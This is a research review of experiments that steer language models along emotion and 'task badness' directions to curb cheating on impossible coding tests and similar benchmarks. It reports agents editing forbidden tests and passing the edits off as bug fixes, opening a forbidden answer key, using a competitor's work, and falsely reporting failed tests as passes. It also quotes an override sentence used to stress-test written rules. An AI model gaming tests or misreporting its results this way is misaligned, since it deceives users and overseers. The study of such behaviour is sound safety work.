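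Peiris also suggests computing the cosine between each concealment feature and the emotion vectors, but individual cosines can understate their combined overlap. The "unsafe and risky code" feature has a cosine of only 0.13 with its nearest emotions, yet ten perpendicular emotion directions, each with that cosine, would together account for 17% of its squared length (10 × 0.13²). Real emotion vectors overlap, so the figure for those ten is probably lower. A better measure would be the share of each feature that lies in the span of all 171 vectors, compared with the same share for features unrelated to misconduct.

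For the failed tasks, Peiris proposes checking whether features for cheating become active before desperation rises. Peiris says that if they come first, or at the same time, desperation is a correlate of the situation and not a cause of the cheating. That doesn't follow, because the features might represent an opportunity to cheat that the model takes only once desperation is high enough. And if desperation came first, an earlier representation of the situation could still have produced both. Timing can rule out some causal explanations, but determining whether desperation causes the cheating takes an intervention, as Peiris accepts when discussing what would follow if the emotion vectors turned out to miss the relevant structure.

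One such experiment would use four sets of stories, with desperate or calm characters who have few or many options. Let μ be the average activity for each set, with the letters D and C for the emotion and F and M for the number of options. The two directions are

emotion = ½[(μ_DF − μ_CF) + (μ_DM − μ_CM)]

situation = ½[(μ_DF − μ_DM) + (μ_CF − μ_CM)]

Each direction averages over the other factor. Peiris would be right about cheating if steering along the situation direction changed it and steering along the emotion direction at a matched dose did not. The opposite result would favour functional emotions. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues took a step towards this test by separating the emotional part of task badness from the rest.

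Either hypothesis can be made to fit almost any result after the fact. Peiris makes this complaint about functional emotions, arguing that if positive emotion explains destruction, desperation explains cheating and some unnamed state explains concealment, no finding could count against the view. The same complaint applies to situations, because there is no fixed list of them and for any pattern of activity someone can describe a context that fits, such as "an agent presenting completed work". Researchers on either side would therefore need to name the vector, the behaviour and the direction of the change before running the experiment.

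### Emotions as changes in processing

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross object to the phrase "functional emotions" for a different reason. They argue that emotions have two functions, interpreting situations and reorganising how the mind works in response. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last throughout the episode. They grant that Claude partly performs the first function, but argue that its emotion vectors only alter what it writes, as any other feature of the context would. They therefore consider "semantic representations of emotional concepts" a better description.

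They add that a consistent vector for each emotion is a reason for doubt, since brain imaging shows that the same emotion produces variable patterns of activity. This part of the argument is weak, because averaging over 1,200 stories yields one vector per emotion however much the stories differ. The existence of the vector is therefore little evidence of consistency.

The argument about processing is stronger, but the evidence is thinner than Goldenberg and Gross suggest. A model carries out the same sequence of operations for every token, but the weight it gives to earlier tokens depends on the residual stream, so steering could narrow its attention. The experiments they discuss also concerned what Claude wrote and preferred. In Mythos Preview, emotion vectors changed how often the model stopped to think before acting, which looks like at least a small reorganisation of its processing. Goldenberg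 and Gross say they would accept evidence of sustained changes in attention, processing speed and the likelihood of different responses. The dispute matters for calming mainly because it affects how far we should expect a steering effect to spread. If "calm" is only a concept that influences the next words, there is less reason to expect it to change an agent's attention or persistence over a whole task.

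### Directions that track how well a task is going

Other researchers have found directions that resemble distress or calm without using emotional stories. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked in Qwen3-8B for a representation of whether the current approach is likely to succeed. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. For the first paragraph written after the player had worked out the rule, they subtracted Qwen3-8B's average activity before the dash from its average activity after it.

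The direction distinguished the two kinds of token for 25 rules that the researchers had held back, with a score above 0.95 (0.5 is chance). Position may explain part of that score, because the tokens after the dash always come later in the paragraph. The results on other tasks are harder to explain by position. On competition mathematics problems, activity along the direction dropped just before the model changed its approach. Steering towards high value made the model more likely to say that its partial solution would succeed, and less likely to say that it would fail when the researchers asked that instead. The model also backtracked less, and on coding problems it wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects.

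Steering did not detectably change the model's preferences in the experiments. When Jiang and colleagues raised the value of one option in a list, the model did not pick it more often. The axis seems instead to affect how confidently the model continues its current course of action.

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) found a similar direction by training models in a maze (*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*). Williams describes the set-up for a small Qwen model. Each tile held one of three emojis chosen to have no pleasant or unpleasant associations. One gave a reward, one a penalty and one a tiny deduction per step. The model read a text description of the neighbouring tiles and answered with a compass direction. After training, the researchers averaged the model's activity on routes that ended at the penalty tile and subtracted the average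 for the other routes, then did the same for the reward tile.

The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. The method itself produces some opposition, since the cosine between the vectors would be −0.5 even if the three kinds of route were equally common and their average activities equally far apart. A value near −1 means that the neutral routes lie roughly between the other two, as they would on a scale from bad to good.

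Steering towards the penalty end made the model write more negatively, express more doubt about its answers, refuse more requests and get stuck in loops of self-correction. Steering towards the reward end had the opposite effects. The same steering worked on models that had never been trained on the maze, so Han and colleagues conclude that the training used a direction the model already had. They call it functional welfare, an estimate of how well things are going for the system relative to its goals, and make no claim about experience. Williams doubts that such an estimate amounts to pleasure or pain. A chess player can calmly notice that they are losing, and people often become more anxious as they get closer to what they want. The direction also overlaps little with the main pleasantness direction among the emotion vectors. The cosine between them is 0.12, which means the pleasantness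 direction accounts for about 1.4% of its squared length.

These results raise the possibility that a calm vector works partly by increasing the model's estimate that things are going well, which falls between emotion and situation. This could prevent needless backtracking on a solvable task, but on an impossible one it could make the agent stop looking for shortcuts or leave it confident in a fix that doesn't work. Researchers could check by measuring the cosine similarity between their calm vector and a value or welfare axis from the same model, then steering with the calm vector after removing its component along that axis.

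### Rejection and rule-breaking in Gemma 3 27B

Jhaveri and colleagues think that an estimate of success alone doesn't count as welfare, because it doesn't predict what the model will do. A failing agent may cheat, give up or become cautious. They reserve the term for welfare-like behaviour that varies with the estimate, and propose tests for when it applies. Several measures should change together, and the state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it. If training has shifted the state, the trained model should also differ from the original when both are given the same conversation, which rules out the trained model's own calmer replies as the cause.

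They applied the tests to Gemma 3 27B, mostly by rejecting its answers. After four rejections on ordinary requests, a judge model rated its frustration at 4.6 out of 10, against 0.3 in matched conversations without rejection. The measures gave different results for where distress was greatest. The "desperation" probe rose most in conversations with a user in crisis, which involved no rejection, so it may have been measuring the user's desperation. Consistent with this, Sofroniew and colleagues found that Sonnet uses the same emotion vectors for itself and other people.

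Rejection also changed behaviour. In 72 new scenarios, the model broke rules or gave up in 65% of runs after seven rejections and in 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key. Readings from the frustration and desperation probes predicted this misbehaviour even after adjusting for the number of rejections. Each standard deviation increase in the readings went with about 31% higher odds of misbehaviour. The judge's rating of frustration in the text did not predict it.

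Steering to add desperation lowered misbehaviour by 4.0 percentage points, while steering along a random direction of the same length lowered it by 4.2. The situational hypothesis would lead us to expect this result, in which a direction predicts misconduct but steering along it has no special effect. However, the steering interventions were small, and Berg and Kaiser's method had found no robust effect of hidden valence in this model. Jhaveri and colleagues call the result weak evidence against a causal role, which seems right.

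Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, worked better. Some versions were trained on the model's own correct mathematics solutions, narrated in a calm or neutral tone, with or without extra practice at finding and fixing errors. Another version was trained to have a joyful character, and another was trained on invented documents that present failure as a normal part of long efforts. The table gives changes in percentage points from the original model. The middle column shows the part of the change that appeared only after rejection, and the last column shows the change in how often the model repaired an error planted in its reasoning.

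| Training | Misbehaviour after seven rejections | Part specific to rejection | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions, error practice | −18.5 | −3.8 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral solutions, error practice | −16.3 | +2.0 | About the same |
| Calm solutions only | −11.7 | +2.6 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| Joyful character | −29.2 | −12.5 | −5.2 |
| Documents about failure | −39.1 | −18.7 | −22.7 |

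Neutral solutions lowered frustration about as well as calm ones, so the calm tone did not explain the effect. Both also reduced misbehaviour when nobody had rejected the model's answers, so most of the improvement had little to do with relieving distress. Only the joyful character and the documents clearly reduced the extra misbehaviour that rejection caused, and both made the model worse at repairing errors. The joyful model also caught 24.5% of errors planted in complete solutions, against 40.5% for the original. Registering failure less strongly could explain both the reduced misbehaviour and the poorer repair, because the model would have less to be distressed about and less to correct. However, each of these two versions was trained only once, so the two changes could still have appeared together by accident of the training material.

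## Cheating on impossible coding tests in Qwen3.6-27B

In Gemma 3 27B, steering along a desperation direction affected misbehaviour no more than steering along a random one. The result was clearer in Qwen3.6-27B, a newer open-weight model. In November 2026, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues gave it a coding task that can't be completed without cheating, subtracted several directions one at a time at the same dose, and counted how often it cheated. Subtracting a random vector made no difference, subtracting the direction for an unrelated emotion reduced cheating a little, and subtracting the direction for task badness reduced it by more than half.

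### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

The tasks come from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a benchmark that alters the unit tests of ordinary coding problems. Unit tests are short checks that compare a program's output with the expected result. Some alterations change one expected value, so that a function that should return 4 has to return 5. Others keep the original check and add a copy with a different answer, so that the same call has to return both 4 and 5. The two Qwen tasks below are of the second kind, and both come from Astropy, a software library for astronomers.

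The instructions tell the agent, in capital letters, not to modify the tests, and to stop if it finds one that is logically flawed. The agent can submit up to ten times and sees the test results each time. Since no honest program can satisfy both checks, any pass means the agent broke the rules. Zhong and colleagues saw agents do this in four ways: editing the test, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, tracking calls so that the second answer differed from the first, and writing special code for the exact inputs in the tests. In the Qwen experiments, a run counted as cheating if the agent modified or deleted a test.

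Whether every such edit counts as cheating is debatable. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, object that an agent may treat an obviously contradictory test as broken and repair it openly, which is disobedient but not deceptive. However, agents don't seem to be very open about these repairs. On similar impossible tasks in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a Qwen model edited the test file in 18 episodes despite the instruction not to, and described the edit as a bug fix. Of 264 cheating episodes from three models, only 72 (27%) ended in a report that made the contradiction plain. Qwen3.6-27B gave similar excuses, typically that the test contained a typo. The cheating rate is therefore a good measure of how often the agent broke an explicit instruction, but a poorer measure of how often it meant to deceive anyone.

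### A direction for tasks that go badly

The narratives used to build the task badness direction describe someone partway through a task, such as restoring a chair or merging two versions of a program. Each model wrote its own narratives, with each narrative following one of four briefs. In one brief, the task goes badly. Attempts fail in unexpected ways, fixes break something else, and the remaining work grows. In another, the task goes well, and each step does roughly what the person expected. The other two briefs are controls. In one, the work is hard and slow, but every failure narrows down the problem. In the other, the work has stalled for a harmless reason, such as a late delivery.

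The instructions prohibited emotional words and any statement of how the task was going. A narrative could only describe events, such as a fix that stops a crash but makes another test time out.

To check what the resulting direction tracks, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues showed the models a failed test followed by a sentence stating how many times the fix had failed and how many seconds the test had taken. The reading rose with the number of failures and levelled off at about ten. Raising the number of seconds had no comparable effect, so the direction does not simply respond to large numbers. The words it makes more likely also concern the work, and many mean "unable" or "attempt", whereas the desperation direction favours words such as "panic" and "helpless".

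### Six directions at the same dose

The main comparison used a dose of −0.25, a quarter of the residual stream's length, on a task where the unsteered model cheated in 97% of runs.

| Direction subtracted | Cheating | Fall in points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97% | 0 | 83–99% |
| Nostalgia | 83% | 14 | 66–93% |
| Task impossibility | 80% | 17 | 63–90% |
| Hard but progressing | 77% | 20 | 59–88% |
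| Desperation | 64% | 33 | 51–75% |
| Task badness | 39% | 58 | 28–52% |

The table's intervals are reconstructed from assumed run counts, because Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues draw 95% intervals on a chart but don't state in the text how many runs they rest on. The first four rates all match whole numbers of cheating runs out of 30, so the table uses 30 runs for each. The last two don't, and a 25-point gap with the reported p-value below 0.01 requires roughly 50 or more runs per direction, so the table uses 60.

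Subtracting the nostalgia vector lowered cheating by 14 points, although nostalgia has no obvious connection with failing tests. Subtracting desperation lowered it by 33 points. If effects add, 14 of those points could be achieved with an unrelated emotion, which leaves 19 for desperation itself. With the assumed numbers of runs, the standard error of that remainder is about 9 points, so its true value could be anywhere from almost zero to the high thirties. Taking the same 14 points off the effect of task badness leaves 44, nearly five standard errors above zero.

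Effects probably don't add in percentage points here, because a rate of 97% is close to the ceiling. At 97% the odds of cheating are about 32 to 1. Subtracting nostalgia cut them by a factor of 6.6, desperation by 18 and task badness by 51. The reduction factor for desperation was therefore only 2.7 times that for nostalgia, and the factor for task badness was 7.6 times as large. On the log-odds scale, nostalgia's effect is nearly two thirds of desperation's, compared with 42% in percentage points. On either scale, subtracting task badness has an effect beyond that of subtracting an arbitrary emotion. The evidence for desperation is weak. Subtracting it reduced cheating by 13 points more than subtracting the hard-but-progressing direction did, a difference of about 1.3 standard errors, so these data do not show that subtracting desperation works better than subtracting plain difficulty.

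The random control used a single vector, so a comparison by rank alone can't give a p-value below 0.5. Nostalgia and the two directions about difficulty are more informative controls because they also come from stories. Other directions matter too, since *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* changed cheating in the same model with a vector that has almost nothing to do with emotion. Every rate in the table comes from many runs of one task. This makes the estimates precise for that task, but the directions could rank differently on another bug with different contradictory tests.

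The comparison also lacks a low-energy direction such as "tired", so we have to judge from the agent's behavior whether subtracting task badness merely made it do less.

### Cheating at each dose

On the same task, cheating fell steadily as Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted more task badness.

| Dose | Cheating | Odds of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 32 to 1 |
| −0.125 | 83% | 4.9 to 1 |
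| −0.25 | 39% | 0.64 to 1 |
| −0.375 | 10% | 0.11 to 1 |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0 |

Each of the first three steps divides the odds by about 6 to 8. If that pattern continued, the rate at −0.5 would be about 2%, so a small set of runs could easily contain no cases.

Only the part of the curve up to −0.25 is evidence that calming reduces cheating. Beyond that point, the agent increasingly mistook failed tests for passed ones, so something other than relief from pressure was lowering the rate by then. The curve stays smooth past −0.25, so the cheating rate alone doesn't show where the cause changed.

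For comparison, half the dose of task badness did as much as the full dose of nostalgia, since both brought the rate to 83%.

A rate of 97% leaves little room for an increase, so Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested the other direction on a second task, where the unsteered model cheated 41% of the time. Adding task badness raised this to 75% at a dose of +0.125 and to 87% at +0.25. Damage is a poor explanation for that rise, as it was for the rise in blackmail under desperation in Sonnet 4.5. Adding desperation at +0.25 raised the rate nearly as much, to 83%, so task badness had an advantage over desperation only when the researchers subtracted each one. However, the reported rise and fall come from different tasks, and testing both negative and positive doses on the second task would provide stronger evidence.

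The doses are also far larger than any natural variation. When the unsteered model was about to cheat, its task badness reading was roughly 6% of the residual stream's length, compared with nearly 1% in runs on a solvable version of the task. Subtracting 25% takes the reading to about −19%. This pushes the agent well past the state it would be in if the work were going well, into a region that the model may seldom visit on its own. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues therefore conclude that natural variation along this direction probably accounts for only part of natural cheating.

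### Longer honest effort

At −0.25, runs that did not cheat kept submitting honest fixes until they reached the submission limit. If the agent had cheated less because it had lost its drive, it should have stopped sooner. Runs that still cheated first edited the tests at a median of turn 62, compared with turn 45 without steering. With task badness added, the agent gave up on honest attempts sooner, and its reasoning became more resigned, with remarks about going in circles.

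The later median doesn't prove that steering prolonged any particular run. It covers 39% of the steered runs but 97% of the unsteered ones, and it would also rise if steering had mainly prevented early cheating and left late cheating alone. But weaker goal pursuit predicts shorter efforts, and neither explanation of the later median supports that prediction.

The results at this dose also count against the other explanations for a drop in cheating. The model recognised the contradiction in the tests as reliably as before. In runs without cheating, it pointed out the contradiction in 99% of its replies to a rejected submission, so it was not overlooking its failure. It also kept submitting code, so it was not refusing the task. Incoherence is unlikely because fragments of tool calls appeared in its ordinary prose no more often than without steering, and its scores on general benchmarks stayed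 within two points.

Jhaveri and colleagues argue that desperation steering can change misconduct without changing a model's goals or how well it understands its situation. The Qwen runs measured this understanding, which earlier work had assumed stayed the same. From a dose of −0.25 to +0.25, the agent's behaviour changed a great deal, but its view of the tests did not.

The instructions told the agent to stop when it found a flawed test. The steered agent reported the flaw but then used its remaining submissions on fixes that could not work. This is far better than editing the test, but it isn't what the user asked for. Letting the agent end the task by flagging it for a human might help. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents this option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Giving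 a steered agent the same option would show whether it persists because it is still trying to pass the tests or because it has no honest way to finish.

The persistence might also have a simpler explanation. Jiang and colleagues found that steering Qwen3-8B along the value axis, towards "on the right track", made it stick with its current approach, and subtracting task badness could amount to the same intervention. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt the value axis in Qwen3.6-27B and found that its cosine with task badness was 0.00, which suggests the two are unrelated. But the rebuilt axis was weak, scoring 0.71 on its own held-out data where the original had scored above 0.95, and it did not separate narratives of tasks going well from those of tasks going badly. A better version might overlap more with task badness.

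### The mood part and the task part

Subtracting task badness worked better than subtracting desperation. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also tested the two parts of the task badness vector separately: the mood part (the combination of 53 emotion directions) and the task part (the remainder). They rescaled each part to unit length and subtracted it at a dose of 0.25. Subtracting the mood part reduced cheating from 97% to 33%, and subtracting the task part reduced it to 70%.

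If there were 30 runs each, as these percentages again suggest, the gap between the two is about three standard errors, so the mood part very likely has the stronger effect at equal doses. It also has a stronger effect than desperation alone. The emotions closest to it are "desperate", "overwhelmed", "ashamed" and "frustrated", and a blend of these apparently has more effect than any one of them.

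It does not follow that mood explains most of the 58-point fall under the whole vector. The mood part accounts for 34% of the vector's squared length and the task part for 66%. If m and t are the two parts at unit length, then

v = √0.34 m + √0.66 t ≈ 0.58 m + 0.81 t

A dose of 0.25 along v therefore moves the state by about 0.15 along m, the mood part, and 0.20 along t, the task part. The separate experiments gave each part the full 0.25, which is 1.7 times the dose m receives within v and 1.2 times the dose t receives. The comparison shows which part has the larger effect at equal strength, but not how much each contributes to the effect of v.

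The whole vector's effect on the logarithm of the odds of cheating was nearly proportional to its dose. If the same is true of each part, then scaled back to their usual doses, the mood part would divide the odds by about 11 and the task part by about 8, so they would contribute almost equally. This estimate is rough, because the two factors together predict a cheating rate of about 25%, lower than the 39% that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues observed. It is still a reason not to credit mood with nearly all of the effect. Steering with each part at its usual dose would resolve the question and require two more sets of runs.

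Peiris suggests that emotion vectors stand in for situations. If only the situation mattered, the task part of the split should have produced the effect, but it produced the smaller share at equal dose. This somewhat favours emotion, but the labels are too imprecise to support a much stronger conclusion. Emotional stories are full of failures and dwindling options, so any representation of failure that the 53 emotion directions share ends up in the mood part. The span of those directions also contains 34% of the task badness vector, even though the narratives contained no emotional language. Either the model attributes distress to people whose work is failing, or the emotion directions partly encode failing work, and the overlap can't distinguish between these explanations.

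The task part is not pure either. It has a cosine of 0.57 with a direction for task impossibility that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built from separate stories and cleared of emotion. That direction accounts for about a third of the task part's squared length, and they acknowledge that the rest may include material unrelated to the state of the task. Subtracting a random direction from within the emotional span would be a useful addition, because it would show how far cheating falls when the mixture of emotions removed is arbitrary.

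### GPT-OSS-20B

In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a random vector reduced cheating more than the task badness vector did. The agent had instructions to solve a competitive programming problem itself, but its environment contained a planted function that returned the answer. Unlike the Astropy tasks, this one can be solved without cheating.

| Steering | Runs that cheated | Rate | 95% interval |
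|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 of 198 | 18.7% | 14–25% |
| Task badness subtracted, dose 0.10 | 6 of 150 | 4.0% | 2–8% |
| First random vector | 1 of 146 | 0.7% | 0–4% |
| Second random vector | 28 of 150 | 18.7% | 13–26% |

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues report that the fall from 18.7% to 4.0% failed the criterion for a direction-specific effect that they had registered before the experiment. The fall is too large to be luck, and it still looks significant against the two random vectors pooled, with which the model cheated in 29 of 296 runs (p = 0.021). But the pooled rate of about 10% represents neither vector, since one had no effect and the other nearly eliminated cheating. Because one of the two random vectors reduced cheating at least as much, the rank formula given earlier yields p = (1 + 1)/(2 + 1), or 0.67.

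The successful random vector reduced cheating by making GPT-OSS-20B reason for longer. It tripled the length of the model's output and raised the share of problems solved honestly to 60%, so the model relied less on the planted function. The vector made the agent more able to act, not less, and its effect had nothing to do with calm. A fall in cheating can therefore have a benign cause that nobody intended.

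Adding task badness did not support a causal role. At a dose of +0.05, the cheating rate was 16.5%, slightly below the unsteered rate. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that readings in this model's failing runs are already so high that steering cannot raise the state much further. That may be so, but adding task badness did not increase cheating, and steering the other way had no effect specific to task badness, so the Qwen result has not carried over to GPT-OSS-20B.

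### Gemma-4-31B on two tasks

Gemma-4-31B resembled Qwen more closely, at least on ImpossibleBench. Without steering, it cheated in 42% of runs (44 to 60 runs per condition). Subtracting task badness lowered the rate to 31% at a dose of 0.06 and to 20% at 0.12, while adding it at 0.06 raised the rate to 56%. This trend is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 2 × 10⁻⁵). The Qwen experiment did not report a dose-response curve covering both subtraction and addition on a single task. Subtracting desperation had no effect on Gemma at the smaller dose but reduced cheating to 28% at the larger one, so it was only slightly less effective than subtracting task badness here.

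The random control was also better matched. A model's activity hardly varies along a typical random direction, so a push of standard length may either be irrelevant or take the activity far outside its normal range. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues chose a random direction along which Gemma's activity varies as much as it does along task badness. Steering with it did not significantly change cheating at either dose. However, they tested only one such direction, and the GPT-OSS-20B results give reason to be wary of relying on just one.

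The second Gemma task comes from CheatBench. The agent plays a contractor who has to write a document for a client, and an automatic reviewer never accepts the work. Each review reveals the location of a competitor's document. Opening that document and using its content counts as cheating. Each condition had 100 runs.

| Steering | Cheating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 26–45% |
| Task badness subtracted, dose 0.06 | 32% | 24–42% |
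| Task badness added, dose 0.06 | 43% | 34–53% |
| Desperation subtracted, dose 0.06 | 37% | 28–47% |
| Random, matched for natural variation | 44% | 35–54% |

None of the steered rates differs significantly from the unsteered one. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues think this is because the instructions never explicitly forbid the competitor's document and Gemma's reasoning gives little sign that it sees a violation. They infer that task badness drives cheating only when a model knowingly breaks a rule.

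Phan and colleagues deliberately left the prohibition implicit. They argue that an explicit ban would test whether the model follows instructions rather than whether it is honest, and that people don't usually list every form of plagiarism when they assign work. CheatBench may therefore count as cheating what the model regards as research, while ImpossibleBench may count as cheating what the model regards as repairing a broken test.

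These numbers hardly test the idea that steering works only on knowing violations. With 100 runs per condition, the observed fall of 3 points is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 10. The same dose lowered cheating on ImpossibleBench by 11 points, which is well inside that range. Adding task badness also moved the rate 8 points in the expected direction. The table has no row for a dose of 0.12, where the ImpossibleBench effect first became clear. Until someone tests that dose, "no detectable effect at a small dose" is a fairer description than "no effect".

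### Steering directly against cheating

Researchers who only want an agent to stop cheating can steer against cheating directly instead of changing the agent's mood. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) did this in October with the closely related Qwen3.5-27B. A judge model marked sentences from the model's own runs on contradictory coding problems, identifying where the agent planned a cheat and where it declined one. They used the direction between the two kinds of sentence as their steering vector. This vector is almost entirely about cheating, whereas Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues kept cheating out of their narratives.

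They applied it in two ways. One was ordinary addition. The other, called capping, leaves a token alone unless its reading along the unit direction v exceeds a threshold τ, and then removes only the excess:

h ← h − max(0, v·h − τ) v

They also trained a separate vector by gradient descent to make the model more likely to write sentences such as a promise to submit its honest attempt, and less likely to write ones committing it to a hack. For comparison, they gave an unsteered model a page of rules against gaming tests. The table shows some of the results. Strengths are in raw units, not fractions of the residual stream's length, so they can't be compared with the doses above.

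| Intervention | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Neither | Solved the original problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 13% | 75% |
| Cheating direction subtracted, strength 4 | 2% | 88% | 10% | 70% |
| Cheating direction subtracted, strength 6 | 0% | 78% | 22% | 77% |
| Cheating direction capped at −8 | 3% | 72% | 25% | 77% |
| Trained vector added, strength 16 | 0% | 92% | 8% | 82% |
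| Written rules | 2% | 78% | 20% | 77% |

Each rate comes from 60 runs, two on each of 30 problems. The 90% interval is 18–37% for the unsteered cheating rate and 0–4% for a rate of zero, so cheating clearly fell. The fourth column shows the remaining runs, which ended with neither cheating nor an honest submission. With capping at −8, cheating fell by 24 points but honest submissions rose by only 12, so more runs ended with neither. Adding the trained vector did better, because honest submissions rose by more than cheating fell. With 60 runs, differences of this size in the fourth column could easily be noise, but a paper on calming would benefit from reporting the same columns.

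The capability check is the share of original, uncorrupted problems the model solves. Most interventions left this share within a few points of the unsteered 75%, but the interval around that figure is 65–83%, so the check could miss a loss of several points.

Meek and colleagues found that their direction affects effort in the opposite way from task badness. They built another direction from how the model's activity changes as it nears the end of a stretch of reasoning and is about to act. Steering away from cheating pushed the model partly towards that point, making it more inclined to finish and submit a failing solution. This makes sense because when the agent declines to cheat, it often decides in the same sentence to accept failure and move on.

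Two ways of steering related models against the same kind of cheating therefore produce different behavior. The model steered toward less task badness keeps trying until its submissions run out, while the model steered away from cheating tends to hand in what it has. On an impossible task, handing in what it has is closer to the instructions, but a less persistent agent would do the same. Only the solve rate on the original problems suggests that the steering doesn't make the model more ready to give up in general. A mix of easy and very hard solvable problems would test this better than an average over 30 problems.

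The experiment also didn't test a random vector, so it can't show how much of the drop is specific to the cheating direction. And the written rules worked about as well as steering, with far less effort. Meek and colleagues reply that rules are fragile. When they added a sentence telling the agent that its only goal was to pass the tests and that it should disregard any rule to the contrary, most of the rules' benefit disappeared. That is a fair test of the rules, but they didn't try the same sentence on the steered model, so they haven't tested whether steering is more robust, as they expect.

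## Strong doses that stop an agent from noticing failure

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues reduced cheating in Qwen3.6-27B to zero with a dose of −0.5, twice the dose in their main comparison. The agent no longer edited the tests, but in 13 of 20 episodes it repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed.

### Failed tests that the agent took for passes

The test program prints one character per test: a dot for a pass, an "s" for a skipped test and an "F" for a failure. In one reply after a rejected submission, the agent copied out the row of characters, found the F and wrote that it confirmed a pass. The agent could still read the output, but it misunderstood what the F meant. This looks like an error rather than a lie, since an agent trying to hide a failure would be unlikely to point to the F.

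The agent also explained less often why the task was impossible. In runs without cheating, the share of replies to a rejection that pointed out the contradiction fell from 99% at −0.25 to 54% at −0.375 and 10% at −0.5. Multiplying each figure by the share of runs without cheating gives a rough estimate of how often the agent both avoided cheating and pointed out the contradiction. At −0.375, for example, the agent didn't cheat in 90% of runs, so the estimate is 54% of 90%, or 49%.

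| Dose | Cheated | Didn't cheat, named the contradiction | Did neither | Repeatedly claimed a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | At most 3% | At most 3% | Not stated |
| −0.125 | 83% | At most 17% | At most 17% | Not stated |
| −0.25 | 39% | 60% | 1% | Not stated |
| −0.375 | 10% | 49% | 41% | Not stated |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% | 90% | 65% (13 of 20) |

The two middle columns are approximate because they treat a share of replies as a share of runs. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues plot a measure related to false claims at strong doses but don't give the numbers. They also don't report how many runs ended with the agent honestly stating that it had failed, which a user would most want to know.

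Of the doses in the table, the agent cheats least at −0.5, but it most often stays honest and still notices the problem at −0.25. On this second measure, −0.5 may be no better than −0.125.

The same figures give a rough idea of how much of the later fall in cheating came from the agent not noticing failure. If every run that cheated at −0.375 had noticed the contradiction, adding those runs to the 49% gives 59% that noticed. Had these runs cheated as often as the runs at −0.25, almost all of which noticed, the overall rate would have been 0.59 × 39%, or 23%. The actual rate was 10%. On these assumptions, not noticing explains the fall from 39% to 23%, and something else, perhaps less pressure, explains the rest. At −0.5 only about 10% noticed, so even an unchanged tendency to cheat would have produced, on average, less than one case in 20 runs. The absence of cheating at that dose is therefore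 no evidence that steering relieved any more pressure.

Strongly subtracting the desperation vector also disrupted the model's ability to notice failure. An ordinary emotion vector can therefore cause this problem, not only a vector made from stories about failing work.

Nobody yet knows why strong doses have this effect. Task badness rises as failures accumulate, so the direction may be part of how the model represents failure. A dose of −0.5 would move the reading to about −44% of the residual stream's length, much further from its natural range than a dose of −0.25 would. The overconfidence that Jiang and colleagues produced by steering along the value axis was milder because it concerned unfinished solutions, whereas the agent in the coding task could see the result.

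Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues compared the mood and task parts of the vector at a dose of 0.25, below the point where the agent stops noticing failure, so the comparison doesn't show which part is responsible. If only the task part were, researchers could subtract the mood part and leave the rest alone. The result with desperation makes that less likely.

A user can catch a false claim of success more easily than a doctored test, because the test file is intact and anyone who runs it will see the failure. The user doesn't have this protection on work without automatic tests, such as a literature search or a financial model.

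### Small changes on standard benchmarks

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also ran the steered model on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems that Raj used, and on three other benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. AbstentionBench tests whether a model declines to answer questions that have no definite answer.

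At −0.25, none of the changes was significant. At −0.5, GSM8K fell by 5.8 points (p = 2 × 10⁻⁵) and MMLU-Pro by 3.7 (p = 0.02), while the other two held steady.

The −0.5 dose lowered the GSM8K score by six points, so a team using the three-point limit that Raj used when choosing doses would have rejected it. But a team willing to accept that loss to end cheating would have used the dose, and the somewhat lower mathematics score would not have shown them that the agent misreports its own test results.

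The steady score on AbstentionBench is more surprising, because noticing that a question has no answer seems similar to noticing that a task can't be done. The difference may be that on AbstentionBench the agent has to notice a flaw in someone else's question, while in the coding task it has to recognise that its own attempt has just failed.

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The study steered them with vectors for six personas, including a sycophantic one and a chronically helpless one, and used a judge model to score the coherence of the text. Scores on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, stayed within 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. IFEval scores declined modestly, but coherence broke down at steering strengths too weak for IFEval to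 detect the damage. Multiple-choice questions need only a short answer, so errors probably have little room to build up.

Perplexity is no better as a warning sign. Izawa and colleagues found no clear relation between perplexity and coherence. Jeong found that perplexity stayed low in some small models while they repeated a single word such as "contentment", because repetition is easy to predict. Checking coherence directly would not have been enough in the Qwen experiment, where the agent explained in coherent English that a failure was a pass.

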